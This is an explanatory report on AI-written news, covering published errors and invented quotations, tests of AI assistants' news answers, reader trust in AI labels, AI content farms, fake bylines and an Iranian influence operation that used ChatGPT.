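In November 2022, CNET, an American technology site, began publishing short personal finance guides drafted by an AI system it had designed. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. In January 2023, after critics found errors in one guide, CNET checked all 77 and corrected 41, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases at the trade publication Press Gazette. The best-known error, in a guide to compound interest, was the claim that $10,000 saved at 3 percent would earn $10,300 in a year instead of $300.

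CNET's editor-in-chief said only a small number of the 41 corrections were substantial, and others fixed incomplete company names, transposed digits or vague wording, so the total makes the guides sound worse than they were. But editors had worked on every guide before publication. An editor who is improving the prose can easily miss the error in a sentence like the one about $10,300, because it reads smoothly and the mistake is only apparent if they do the sum.

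In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list on which ten of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelancer had made the list with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too. Tobitt reports that the Sun-Times admitted its editors hadn't reviewed the section before it was printed. King Features and the Inquirer both had rules against using AI in this way, but the freelancer hadn't disclosed it and neither newspaper checked whether the books were real. Readers noticed within two days.

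The 2026 cases mostly involve quotations. An LLM can easily put its summary of someone's views in quotation marks, which makes it look exactly like a real quotation. This happened when the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. According to the editor's note reproduced by Willison (2026), an AI tool had turned a summary of Poilievre's views into a quotation, and the reporter "should have checked the accuracy" of what the tool returned. The article now quotes a speech that Poilievre gave in April, in which he did not call politicians who change parties turncoats. Searching a transcript of the speech for "turncoats" would have shown the error within seconds.

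Ars Technica retracted an article after finding that an AI tool had generated several quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, according to What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI*. The technology site had covered the risks of relying on AI for years. Its editor-in-chief apologized to Shambaugh and to readers.

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article on whether Denmark should ban pesticides or clean its drinking water instead, quoting three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, could find no trace of two of them, and the third had never spoken to Berlingske (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*). Berlingske's editor, Tom Jensen, said that an employee had used an internal AI tool against the newspaper's rules, which don't allow AI to write articles. Berlingske suspended the employee and planned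 to have an outside consultant review the employee's other work.

Experienced journalists can also miss AI errors. Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist at the European newspaper group Mediahuis, relied on ChatGPT and similar tools and published invented quotations in his newsletters. Mediahuis suspended him, according to OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026). That account comes from a database of AI incidents and its summary is AI-generated, but CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people he misquoted, confirms the central point. She learned of the problem after a Dutch freelancer contacted the magazine about a suspicious article.

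Outsiders uncovered several of these errors, which suggests that many others remain in print, because most articles don't get such scrutiny. Poilievre has a staff and millions of people who follow what he says. The county board members in the Suncoast News have neither, and their altered quotations were found only because researchers happened to pick that article.

### AI assistants that answer questions about the news

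Reporters who ask ChatGPT what a politician said are using the same product as the public. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest test of such products. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters, led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, though not always an inaccuracy. Sources were missing or misleading in 31 percent, 20 percent were inaccurate, and 14 percent lacked context. Gemini raised the total, with sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers. The other three assistants averaged about 34 percent for significant problems of any kind. The study had no human-written answers for comparison, and the broadcasters compete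 with these assistants for readers.

The result on quotations is the most relevant to newsrooms. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with the quotation. If a reporter took quotations from ten such answers without checking, the chance of at least one significant problem would be about 72 percent (1 − 0.88^10), assuming the problems are independent.

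The EBU wanted to repeat the study regularly, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first test, in December 2024, to 37 percent in this study. Other tests suggest that newer models do better, though they measure different things. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news in February 2026. The chatbots got 88 percent right on average, and the best four got more than 90 percent, but the best systems lost 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer in their own words. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots with falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots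 may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Human journalists make mistakes too

But newspapers contained many errors long before AI. In 2005 the journalism researcher Scott Maier published a survey of people who had been sources for articles in 14 American newspapers. They reported at least one error in 61 percent of the articles. That is twelve times the rate Russell and colleagues found in human-written articles, mainly because Maier asked people who knew the story firsthand. They could spot a wrong job title or a misunderstood remark that no outside checker would notice. They also complained about matters of judgment, such as missing context.

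So the 5 percent figure greatly underestimates how often human-written articles contain errors of any kind. The 41 percent figure for AI-generated articles is probably too low as well, because the same researchers checked both groups in roughly the same way, and the people who appear in AI-generated articles would surely find more errors in them too. We can therefore learn little from Maier's survey about the gap between the two groups, and that gap is the strongest part of the evidence against AI-written news.

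In a later study of ten newspapers, Maier found that they had corrected fewer than 2 percent of the articles with factual errors. A correction within six weeks, like those in the table above, is slow for the person who was misquoted, but most newspaper errors are never corrected. AI errors may now be more likely to be corrected than ordinary ones because they attract news coverage.

Human and AI errors also differ in kind. Reporters have invented people and quotations without AI, as Jayson Blair did at the New York Times before he resigned in 2003, but they did so deliberately. An honest reporter in a hurry who uses an LLM can publish an invented expert by accident. Editors have usually assumed that the quotations in a colleague's draft are real, and that assumption is much less safe when an LLM wrote the draft or the notes behind it.

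### Does editing remove AI errors?

Many newsrooms that use AI promise that a person checks the result, but errors still get published. CNET's editors worked on all 77 guides, and more than half still needed a correction. The 41 percent in the audit also describes published articles, after whatever editing they got. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a similar problem in a book, which came out with 26 faulty quotations after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

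But this evidence leaves out cases where editors caught the errors. If an editor removes every false claim from an AI draft, no scandal follows. If the editor also rewrites much of the text, Pangram may label the article mixed or human-written, and Russell and colleagues didn't check any mixed articles. Careful editing may be most common in mixed articles, so their error rate would be the most useful thing to measure next. A newsroom could also plant known errors in AI drafts and count how many its editors catch.

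The kind of editing probably matters more than the amount. Rosenbaum's 4,000 changes and CNET's revisions improved the text without testing every claim in it. A fact-checker looks at whether the source, such as a recording, transcript or report, supports each sentence. This can be quick for quotations, because a text search will show whether the exact words are there. Other claims take longer, and confirming that an expert exists may require a phone call.

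The German Press Council, which handles complaints about the press, considers newsrooms fully responsible for what they publish, including AI-generated text, according to the broadcaster DW. Berlingske and the New York Times both accepted that a person should have checked.

Proper checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. It is practical when a newspaper uses an LLM to write up a reporter's own notes, since the reporter was at the meeting and can tell whether the draft is right. At a site like Quartz, one person appears to publish dozens of articles a day, which leaves too little time to check them properly.

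## Do readers trust AI-written news, and does telling them about it help?

Readers who don't know where an article came from rate AI-written news about as highly as human-written news. When a label says AI wrote the text, they trust it slightly less, typically by 2 to 5 percent of the rating scale. Most still want newspapers to tell them. A short explanation of what the AI did can reduce this loss of trust, at least in surveys. The effect of labels on what people read or pay for is much less clear, because the best field evidence comes from a quiz about AI-generated images, not from AI-written articles.

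### Ratings without a label

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly tested template-based news. Graefe and Bohlken combined these experiments in a 2020 meta-analysis. People found human-written news much more readable and of slightly higher quality, but no more credible, according to Altay and Gilardi's summary in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). Most early studies used number-heavy topics such as weather, earthquakes and finance, according to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*. They are therefore weak evidence of how readers would judge a political story written by an LLM.

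News written by LLMs no longer seems less readable than news written by journalists. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) gave 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland two short excerpts on Swiss politics in May 2024. One group read the public broadcaster's originals, another read versions that ChatGPT had rewritten, and a third read excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Their average readability ratings were 3.15, 3.14 and 3.19 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings for expertise and credibility were just as close. The margins of error rule out the AI texts scoring more than about 0.15 points below the originals on any of the three measures. All the AI texts were based on the broadcaster's own articles, so the experiment tested ChatGPT's writing more than its reporting.

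Altay and Gilardi found that when there were no labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines as more accurate than the original headlines for the same stories, by 0.23 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025) had 1,601 people in Spain and the UK rate false news items about gender, climate change and COVID-19. Ratings did not differ significantly between items written by a person and items written by ChatGPT, but they did vary with the topic and the reader's politics.

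Equal ratings are therefore not evidence that AI-written and human-written articles are equally accurate. In the newspaper audit described earlier, the AI-written articles were far more likely to contain a false claim.

### How much a label lowers trust

The most quoted figure, that an AI label lowers trust by 7 to 14 percentage points, greatly overstates the findings of the study it comes from. Luca Cian, who co-wrote the study, repeats the figure in an article for UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches.

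For *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. In the first experiment, each person saw only headlines credited to an AI reporter or only headlines credited to a human. In the second, each person saw both kinds. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 4, and the AI label lowered the average rating by 0.076 points in the first experiment and 0.145 in the second. The paper reports these drops as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, but the scale spans three points, so they are about 2.5 and 4.8 percent of its range. The smaller drop is equivalent to one reader in 13 lowering their rating by one point.

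The same people were much more distrustful when asked about AI reporters in general. In the first experiment, they rated their trust in AI reporters at 2.57 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for human reporters. So readers can dislike the idea of AI journalism a good deal and still believe its articles almost as much.

*Or they could just not use it?*, by Toff and Simon, tested whole articles generated by an AI company on 1,483 Americans. The articles covered the film "Barbie", a BRICS summit and the investigation of Hunter Biden, and were attributed to an invented outlet called Intelligent Press. People who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who didn't. Both groups rated the article itself as about equally accurate and fair, so the label seems to have changed readers' view of the publisher rather than of the text.

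That loss came mainly from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. Readers who distrusted the news altogether showed no change, perhaps because they had little trust to lose. This is a problem for an established newspaper if most of its subscribers trust the news and know how journalists work.

Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people, the first in the US and the second in the US and the UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether ChatGPT or a person had written it.

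| Experiment | What readers rated | Loss from an AI label | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of label per reader | Headline's accuracy (1 to 4) | 0.08 points | 2.5% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both kinds of label | Headline's accuracy (1 to 4) | 0.15 points | 4.8% |
| Toff and Simon | Trust in the outlet (0 to 10) | 0.4 points | 4% |
| Toff and Simon | Article's accuracy (four steps) | 0.03 points (could be chance) | 1% |
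| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | Headline's accuracy (1 to 6) | 0.21 points | 4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | Headline's accuracy (1 to 6) | 0.12 points | 2.4% |

(The last column divides the loss by the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings. Altay and Gilardi divide by the number of steps, so their own percentages are slightly lower.)

The results agree well even though the materials differ a lot. They also show that readers don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, a "false" label lowered a headline's score by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much as the AI label did. The AI label's effect was about the same size as the gain from ChatGPT's wording.

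Other evidence is less direct. Seungahn Nah and two co-authors surveyed more than 1,200 Americans, who considered articles by AI and journalists together more trustworthy than articles by AI alone. The University of Florida's summary, *The impact of generative AI on perceived trust in news media* (2026), doesn't give the size of the difference, and the survey measured attitudes without testing labels. Hedrih reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (2026) that, in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, labels didn't affect how much messages about public policy changed people's views. If the same is true of news, readers may rate an article lower because of its label and still be persuaded by it.

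### What readers think the label means

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant before showing them the headlines. The label had no clear effect when it meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, it lowered ratings about as much as a label with no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see an unexplained label assume full automation, with no human supervision.

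Their own questionnaire suggests a milder assumption. When asked what "AI-generated" means, participants agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they tended to disagree that AI had selected the topic (3.3). They may have imagined a person giving the AI an assignment.

Dolan's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (2025) describes a study in which Bien-Aimé and colleagues gave 269 Americans the same Associated Press health story under one of five bylines and asked what the byline meant. Even when the byline was "by AI", many assumed that a person had been involved. Readers who saw vaguer bylines, such as "with AI assistance", guessed that AI had done anything from checking facts to writing most of the article.

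Some readers who saw the byline "staff writer", with no name and no mention of AI, still thought the newspaper was hiding the use of AI. People who knew more about the media were more likely to assume that AI had done most of the writing, which may help explain why Toff and Simon found that trust fell most among well-informed readers.

### The disclosure dilemma

More than 80 percent of Toff and Simon's participants said news organizations should tell readers when they use AI. Cian cites a survey led by the nonprofit Trusting News in which 94 percent of respondents wanted to know about AI use and 92 percent wanted proof that a person had checked the material. On the evidence above, a newspaper that does what these readers ask will lose a little of their trust.

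Toff and Simon call this the dilemma of AI disclosure, and it gives newspapers a reason to hide their use of AI. In their experiment, disclosure lowered trust in an outlet by 0.4 points. None of these experiments measured how readers react to an outlet that concealed its use of AI, but if getting caught lowered trust by, say, 4 points, an outlet would lose less trust on average by hiding it as long as the chance of getting caught was below 0.4/4, or 10 percent. Few newspapers disclose AI use, and the rest rarely face questions about a particular article. Business Insider has told its journalists that they may draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers, according to Cian.

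The labels in these experiments lowered belief in true headlines by about as much as in false ones, so they made readers a little more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart. If AI-written articles contain more errors, readers should trust them less, and a label that lowers trust may help them. But labels like these would lower trust in a newspaper that checks its AI drafts thoroughly as much as in one that doesn't check them at all.

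### Can a better disclosure avoid the loss?

Experiments on news contradict Cian's claim that disclosing AI use reduces trust by the same amount however a newsroom presents it. In Toff and Simon's study, the label did little harm when the article ended with a list of the sources the AI had used. In Altay and Gilardi's, explaining the journalist's part removed the effect.

Neither answer works in every case. A newsroom can honestly give the reassuring explanation only if a journalist did most of the work, which rules out articles written entirely by AI. A source list can reassure people who never open it, even if the article misquotes a reliable source. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), people interviewed about AI search said they looked for names like CNN among the citations and trusted the answer without clicking.

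Longer explanations of AI use may lower trust. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people political and lifestyle news with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust scores and decisions to subscribe fell only with the detailed version. Both disclosures led people to check sources more often, especially the detailed one. The sample was small, so the study is only weak evidence that a single line is harmless.

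This result seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's, because detailed disclosures usually describe human oversight too. The length of the disclosures may explain the difference. Altay and Gilardi's participants read only a sentence or two, which described a smaller role for AI than they had assumed, while a long notice about oversight and how to report errors may make readers think there is something to worry about. The two studies also used different materials and measures, so we can't tell from them whether length is the reason.

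In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), readers suggested details that open on request, a graphic showing how much of the text came from AI, a signal covering the whole outlet, and a "no AI" label. Details that open on request would keep the notice short without hiding anything. A "no AI" label is risky for any newspaper that can't be sure whether its reporters and guest writers use AI.

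Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust* describes a test on real stories. Newsrooms including inewsource and Swissinfo added notes on AI use to stories, and a journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted material. The notes invited readers to take a survey, which asked whether the label made them more or less likely to trust the story. Using real stories is more realistic than using an invented outlet, but the survey covers only readers who chose to respond, and people are poor judges of how a label affects them. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62 percent of participants expected AI labels to lower their accuracy ratings, which suggests a much bigger effect than the experiment measured.

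### What readers go on to read and pay for

To the researchers' surprise, the Swiss participants were more willing to read the rest of an article when they learned, after rating the excerpts, that ChatGPT had helped produce it. Their average willingness was 2.48 out of 5 for human-written articles, 3.08 for those ChatGPT had rewritten and 3.18 for those it had generated. But the three groups didn't differ in their willingness to read AI-generated news in future, which was below 2.5 in each.

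Gilardi and colleagues think the participants were curious. They had just learned that a text they had rated as ordinary journalism came from ChatGPT, and may have wanted to look for signs they had missed. The extra source-checking in Prajod's experiment could have a similar cause. If curiosity is the reason, the interest would probably fade once AI articles became routine, and labels would be unlikely to bring a newspaper readers. Gilardi's participants also only said they intended to keep reading, and nobody recorded whether they would have.

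The best evidence on behavior comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, the researchers randomly gave 17,199 readers one of two picture quizzes. Readers got 28 percent of the answers right when asked which pictures AI had generated, and 88 percent right when asked where real pictures had been taken.

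The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly lowered their trust in every news source in the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet they visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. Among the roughly 6,200 readers whose subscriptions the newspaper could follow, about 2.9 percent of those who had taken the AI quiz no longer subscribed after five months, compared with 4.1 percent of the others. That is nearly a third fewer, but the difference is only about 37 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

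Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less reliable. If a good newspaper can protect itself better than its rivals, it becomes more valuable by comparison, even though readers trust it less than before. People who found the easier quiz hard behaved no differently from those who didn't, which is evidence against the quiz's difficulty as the explanation. The price readers said they would pay for news didn't clearly change, so a survey alone would not have shown the effect on subscriptions.

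One of the study's authors works for the newspaper. The quiz concerned fake pictures from elsewhere, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the Süddeutsche Zeitung published AI-written articles or labeled them. If readers stay because they believe that people at the newspaper check what is real, AI-written articles could weaken their reason for subscribing. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, a later trial that ended in October 2025, included about 150,000 subscribers of a German outlet. Its size should allow a much firmer answer on subscriptions, but it also tests the effect of information about deepfakes rather than AI-written news.

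### Uncomfortable in surveys, convenient in practice

Surveys show far more resistance to AI-written news than experiments do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, only 12 percent of respondents felt comfortable with news made entirely by AI, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Respondents preferred humans to lead the work, with AI helping behind the scenes on tasks such as editing and translation. The report also found that they expected AI to make news cheaper and faster but less transparent and less trustworthy.

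The share of people who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7 to 10 percent in the institute's broader survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Of active users, 44 percent trust the news they get this way, but only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources.

Many of these users know that the answers can be wrong. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people who would all rather ask AI than visit a news publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said on a panel, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Another study, based on 53 interviews, had similar results. People liked getting quick answers without ads or paywalls and being able to ask follow-up questions, but they still went to established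 outlets for important stories.

The 12 percent figure is compatible with the growing use of chatbots, partly because nine in ten people don't use chatbots for news every week. People who ask a chatbot for a summary have also chosen to use AI and get something in return, while newspaper readers who find an AI label didn't choose it and may see only a saving for the publisher. In experiments by Castelo and colleagues, customers rated service bots lower for a similar reason, but stopped doing so when the company shared the savings. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent with news, such as offering readers a cheaper subscription or coverage of council meetings that no reporter had time to attend.

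### Trust over years

Nearly all of these experiments measured how people reacted within minutes to a few headlines or a single article, often without a familiar publisher's name. Someone who has read the same newspaper for 20 years has other reasons to trust it, and may forgive an AI label or feel betrayed by it.

Repeated labels could reduce trust, or readers could start ignoring them as they do cookie notices. Longoni and colleagues suggest that disclosure might even help if people came to assume that AI writes the news by default. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, seeing several AI labels didn't lower trust in the news overall or belief in the unlabeled headlines. General warnings about AI may reduce trust more than labels do. The quiz in Germany lowered trust in all sources, and *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) also found that information about generative AI made news less believable. That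 effect may be temporary, since a survey of other Süddeutsche Zeitung readers a year later found no difference in concern about misinformation between the two quiz groups.

Trust in news fell to 37 percent in 2026, with declines in 29 of 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. That is the lowest level since the Reuters Institute (2026) began measuring it in 2015. Politics and social media have also changed over that period, and these long-run surveys can't separate their effects on trust from those of AI.

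*AI in the Newsroom*, an ongoing experiment due to run until August 2027, should at least show what people click on. A regional newspaper randomly shows readers articles by journalists, by LLMs or by both together, all based on the same scientific sources. To measure trust over years, a newspaper would also have to label its AI articles for some subscribers and not for others, then compare how many in each group renewed.

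## What does AI-written news do to the wider supply of information?

AI has added a great deal of news-like text to the web, but nobody has measured whether the public knows more or less as a result. By March 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 3,006 sites passing off AI text as human work. There is little evidence on how many people read these sites. Invented authors and experts can reach more people because they appear in publications that readers already know.

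Automation also produces reports on companies, matches and local conditions that no journalist would have written. The best study of this extra coverage found that it increased trading in the shares of the companies covered.

### Websites full of AI text

NewsGuard calls these sites "AI content farms". In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues give four conditions for its list, which covers 16 languages. A site qualifies only if AI produces a substantial part of its content and there is strong evidence, such as chatbot error messages left in articles, that it publishes without much human oversight. It must also be the case that an average reader could assume people wrote the articles and that the site doesn't clearly disclose that AI did.

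NewsGuard (2026), announcing a version of the list for advertisers and platforms, gives the same total but leaves out the condition about oversight. Without that condition, a local newspaper that edits its many AI articles but doesn't disclose that AI wrote them could qualify. Both definitions probably exclude We News, which rewrites other outlets' stories for more than 100 Canadian cities, because it labels the profiles of its "reporters" as AI-generated (The Canadian Press, *Byline or bot?*, 2026).

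According to NewsGuard, the number of sites more than doubled in a year, to 3,006, and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Doubling in a year takes only about 125 new sites a month, so the recent rate is much higher than the year's average. New sites may be appearing faster, but NewsGuard had also begun searching with the AI detector Pangram, which probably found some older ones. NewsGuard's analysts check the detector's results, but the company sells the list, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

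Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. NewsGuard's tracker started with 150 sites, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*, but at that time it counted only sites where AI produced most or all of the content.

Many of the sites earn money from programmatic advertising, in which software places ads without regard to a site's quality. An invented example shows how this can be profitable. Suppose an AI article costs one cent to produce and ads bring in $2 per thousand views. The article covers its cost after five views, while one that cost $100 in a journalist's time needs 50,000. A site that posts 50 AI articles a day, with 100 views each, takes in $10 a day and spends 50 cents on text. One site earns little, but the same software can run hundreds, so a large number of sites doesn't imply a large number of readers.

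Big brands end up paying for some of this through their ads. In October 2025 a site called "News 24" falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard found ads for Expedia, AT&T and other well-known companies alongside the story.

### How many people read them

Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites, filled them with AI-generated content and claimed 50 million page views a month, according to a Futurism investigation summarized by The Canadian Press. That is the largest audience figure, but the company had an interest in exaggerating it. One person can also account for many page views, and some of the visitors may have been loyal readers of the old sites. Futurism later reported that the sites seemed to have stopped publishing.

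Search engines can cut off much of a site's traffic. Google appears to have removed We News from its results, although the site is still online. The detection company Originality.ai judged just over 200 articles by We News's Quebec "correspondent", Geneviève Tremblay, to be AI-generated, and traced them to stories by the CBC, the Montreal Gazette and others.

Graphite estimated that about half of new English-language articles online are mainly AI-generated. A 2025 study by the same firm, the best evidence on how the articles people can find differ from those that exist, found that people had written about 86 percent of the articles that ranked in Google Search. If both figures described the same pool of articles, a human-written article would have been about six times as likely to rank as an AI-generated one. However, search results may include more old articles, which would explain part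 of the difference, and neither figure covers news alone.

A site with few regular readers can still start a rumor. NewsGuard reports that the site CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, which then spread to large American social media accounts. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites on its list, about one in eight, to one pro-Russian operation, Storm-1516, which imitates local newspapers.

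### Invented authors and experts

An invented author needs no website and can get an established publication to supply the readers.

| Name | Where the work or quotes appeared | What raised suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Margaux Blanchard (2025) | Six American and British publications | An unusual payment request, and a pitch that seemed too good to be true |
| A Mississippi Free Press columnist (2026) | Mississippi Free Press | An invoice in a different name |
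| Daniel Robson (2026) | Several Canadian outlets | A refusal to make a video call |
| Dr Eleni Nicolaou (2026) | More than 30 media appearances | No sign of her practice online |

Blanchard's best-known article, published in Wired in May 2025, was about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft. Wired removed it within days, having skipped the usual fact-check and a senior editor's review, Press Gazette reports. Five other publications removed Blanchard's work only after Press Gazette investigated that August. Most of her stories named people whom Press Gazette couldn't trace. She had also offered the editor Jacob Furedi a report from "Gravemont", supposedly a former mining town.

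By then, according to Futurism's *Wired, Tired*, several other outlets had repeated her Wired article, including Mashable, whose associate editor called it a "charming feature". A reader looking for a second source would have found one based on the same invented story.

Editors use earlier publications in much the same way. Each can reasonably assume that the previous editor checked the writer, even if nobody did. In September 2026, an editor at Türkiye Today asked Les Perreaux, who edits the Canadian magazine Policy Options, to vouch for Daniel Robson. Policy Options had published Robson, but Perreaux realized he couldn't vouch for him. Policy Options (2026) withdrew Robson's article because it couldn't resolve its concerns about who he was.

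An LLM makes it easier to get the first acceptance, because it can write a different pitch for every editor with little effort. Suppose nine in ten editors would turn down an invented writer, and their decisions are independent. Someone who pitches 30 editors then has a 96 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^30). The writer can show that published article to the next editor, who may then check less.

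Experts quoted in the news may be AI-generated too. Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, gave advice in Forbes, Vice, Glamour and other outlets. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) reports that her photograph and much of her output appear to be AI-generated, and that Press Gazette couldn't verify that she exists. Her online profiles all led back to a shop that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, removed her. Outlets such as Yahoo also republish other sites' articles, so her 30 media appearances don't mean that 30 journalists checked her credentials.

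Some fake writers have motives other than money or publicity. According to Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026), the Robson persona seemed to exist to attack Moroccan dissidents, and the writer relied on email and rarely phoned Canadian publications. Perreaux considers AI an "accelerant" and thinks the person behind the deception matters more. That seems right, and it suggests that editors should check writers' identities. A video call and a check of the payment details would have caught several of these writers, however good their prose was.

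### Operation "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI disclosed a larger case on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT accounts that appeared to originate in Iran. The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and gave them social media accounts. They instructed ChatGPT in Persian to revise their articles and write cover letters to editors (Iran Journal, *Erfundene Journalisten*, 2026).

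OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had "published or syndicated" under these names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Most were about world politics and the Middle East, and the articles became more frequent after the US-Iran war began in 2026. The count includes republished articles, so the number of different texts may be smaller.

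The British-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count relayed in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts in advance.

The articles apparently reached more people than the operation's social media comments, which drew few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though a given post usually reaches only some of an outlet's followers.

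OpenAI rated the articles at level 4 and the comments at level 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale. The scale measures how far material spreads between kinds of media, and level 4 means roughly that it has reached news outlets, so an article planted in a news outlet can score a 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2024 published on its own websites, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of level 2. OpenAI found no sign that people had shared the sites' articles on social media.

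AI probably saved the Iranian operators labor and improved their English, but it didn't give them a new method. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets. But OpenAI, as quoted by Antoniuk, said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". An older case supports OpenAI's view. In 2020, before LLMs were widely available, the Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 invented writers who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications.

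Banning the accounts also has limits. OpenAI had closed all of them by August 2026, according to Iran Journal, yet the latest article appeared in October. An outlet may have republished an old text, or the operators may have switched to another tool. Editors could have caught the deception earlier by checking the writers' profiles. Instagram's transparency data listed Iran as the location of the account of "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelancer.

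### Coverage that nobody would otherwise write

The best evidence of a benefit comes from AP's automated earnings stories. AP introduced them for some companies earlier than others, so Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu (2018) could compare trading after earnings announcements with and without the stories. Many of the companies had previously had little or no news coverage. The stories contained no new facts, so any effect had to come from summarizing and distributing public information.

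Trading volume and liquidity (the ease of buying or selling shares without moving the price) rose, but share prices didn't adjust to the earnings news any faster or slower. The stories apparently drew investors' attention to companies they would have overlooked, which helps anyone who wants to sell a small company's shares. More trading doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since people who trade a lot often earn less after costs. The stories came from templates and went out through AP, so the findings don't necessarily apply to LLM articles on an unknown site.

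Similarly, AP began automating reports in 2016 on minor league baseball games, few of which would have justified sending a reporter. A match report with 40 readers can be worth having if those readers are the players' parents and the report costs almost nothing to produce. It still has to be readable. In 2023 the American newspaper chain Gannett paused its automated reports on high school sports after readers mocked them. One report called a game "a close encounter of the athletic kind", and another printed the template's blank fields where the teams' mascots should have been.

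Automation can also bring existing information to more people. In Puerto Rico, the newspaper El Vocero worked with AP on software that publishes the US National Weather Service's alerts in Spanish. Le Monde has used machine translation, checked by editors, for its English edition since 2022. A good translation adds no new reporting, but it gives new information to people who can't read the original. However, a mistake in a storm warning could do serious harm, so a person or a strict template needs to control the wording.

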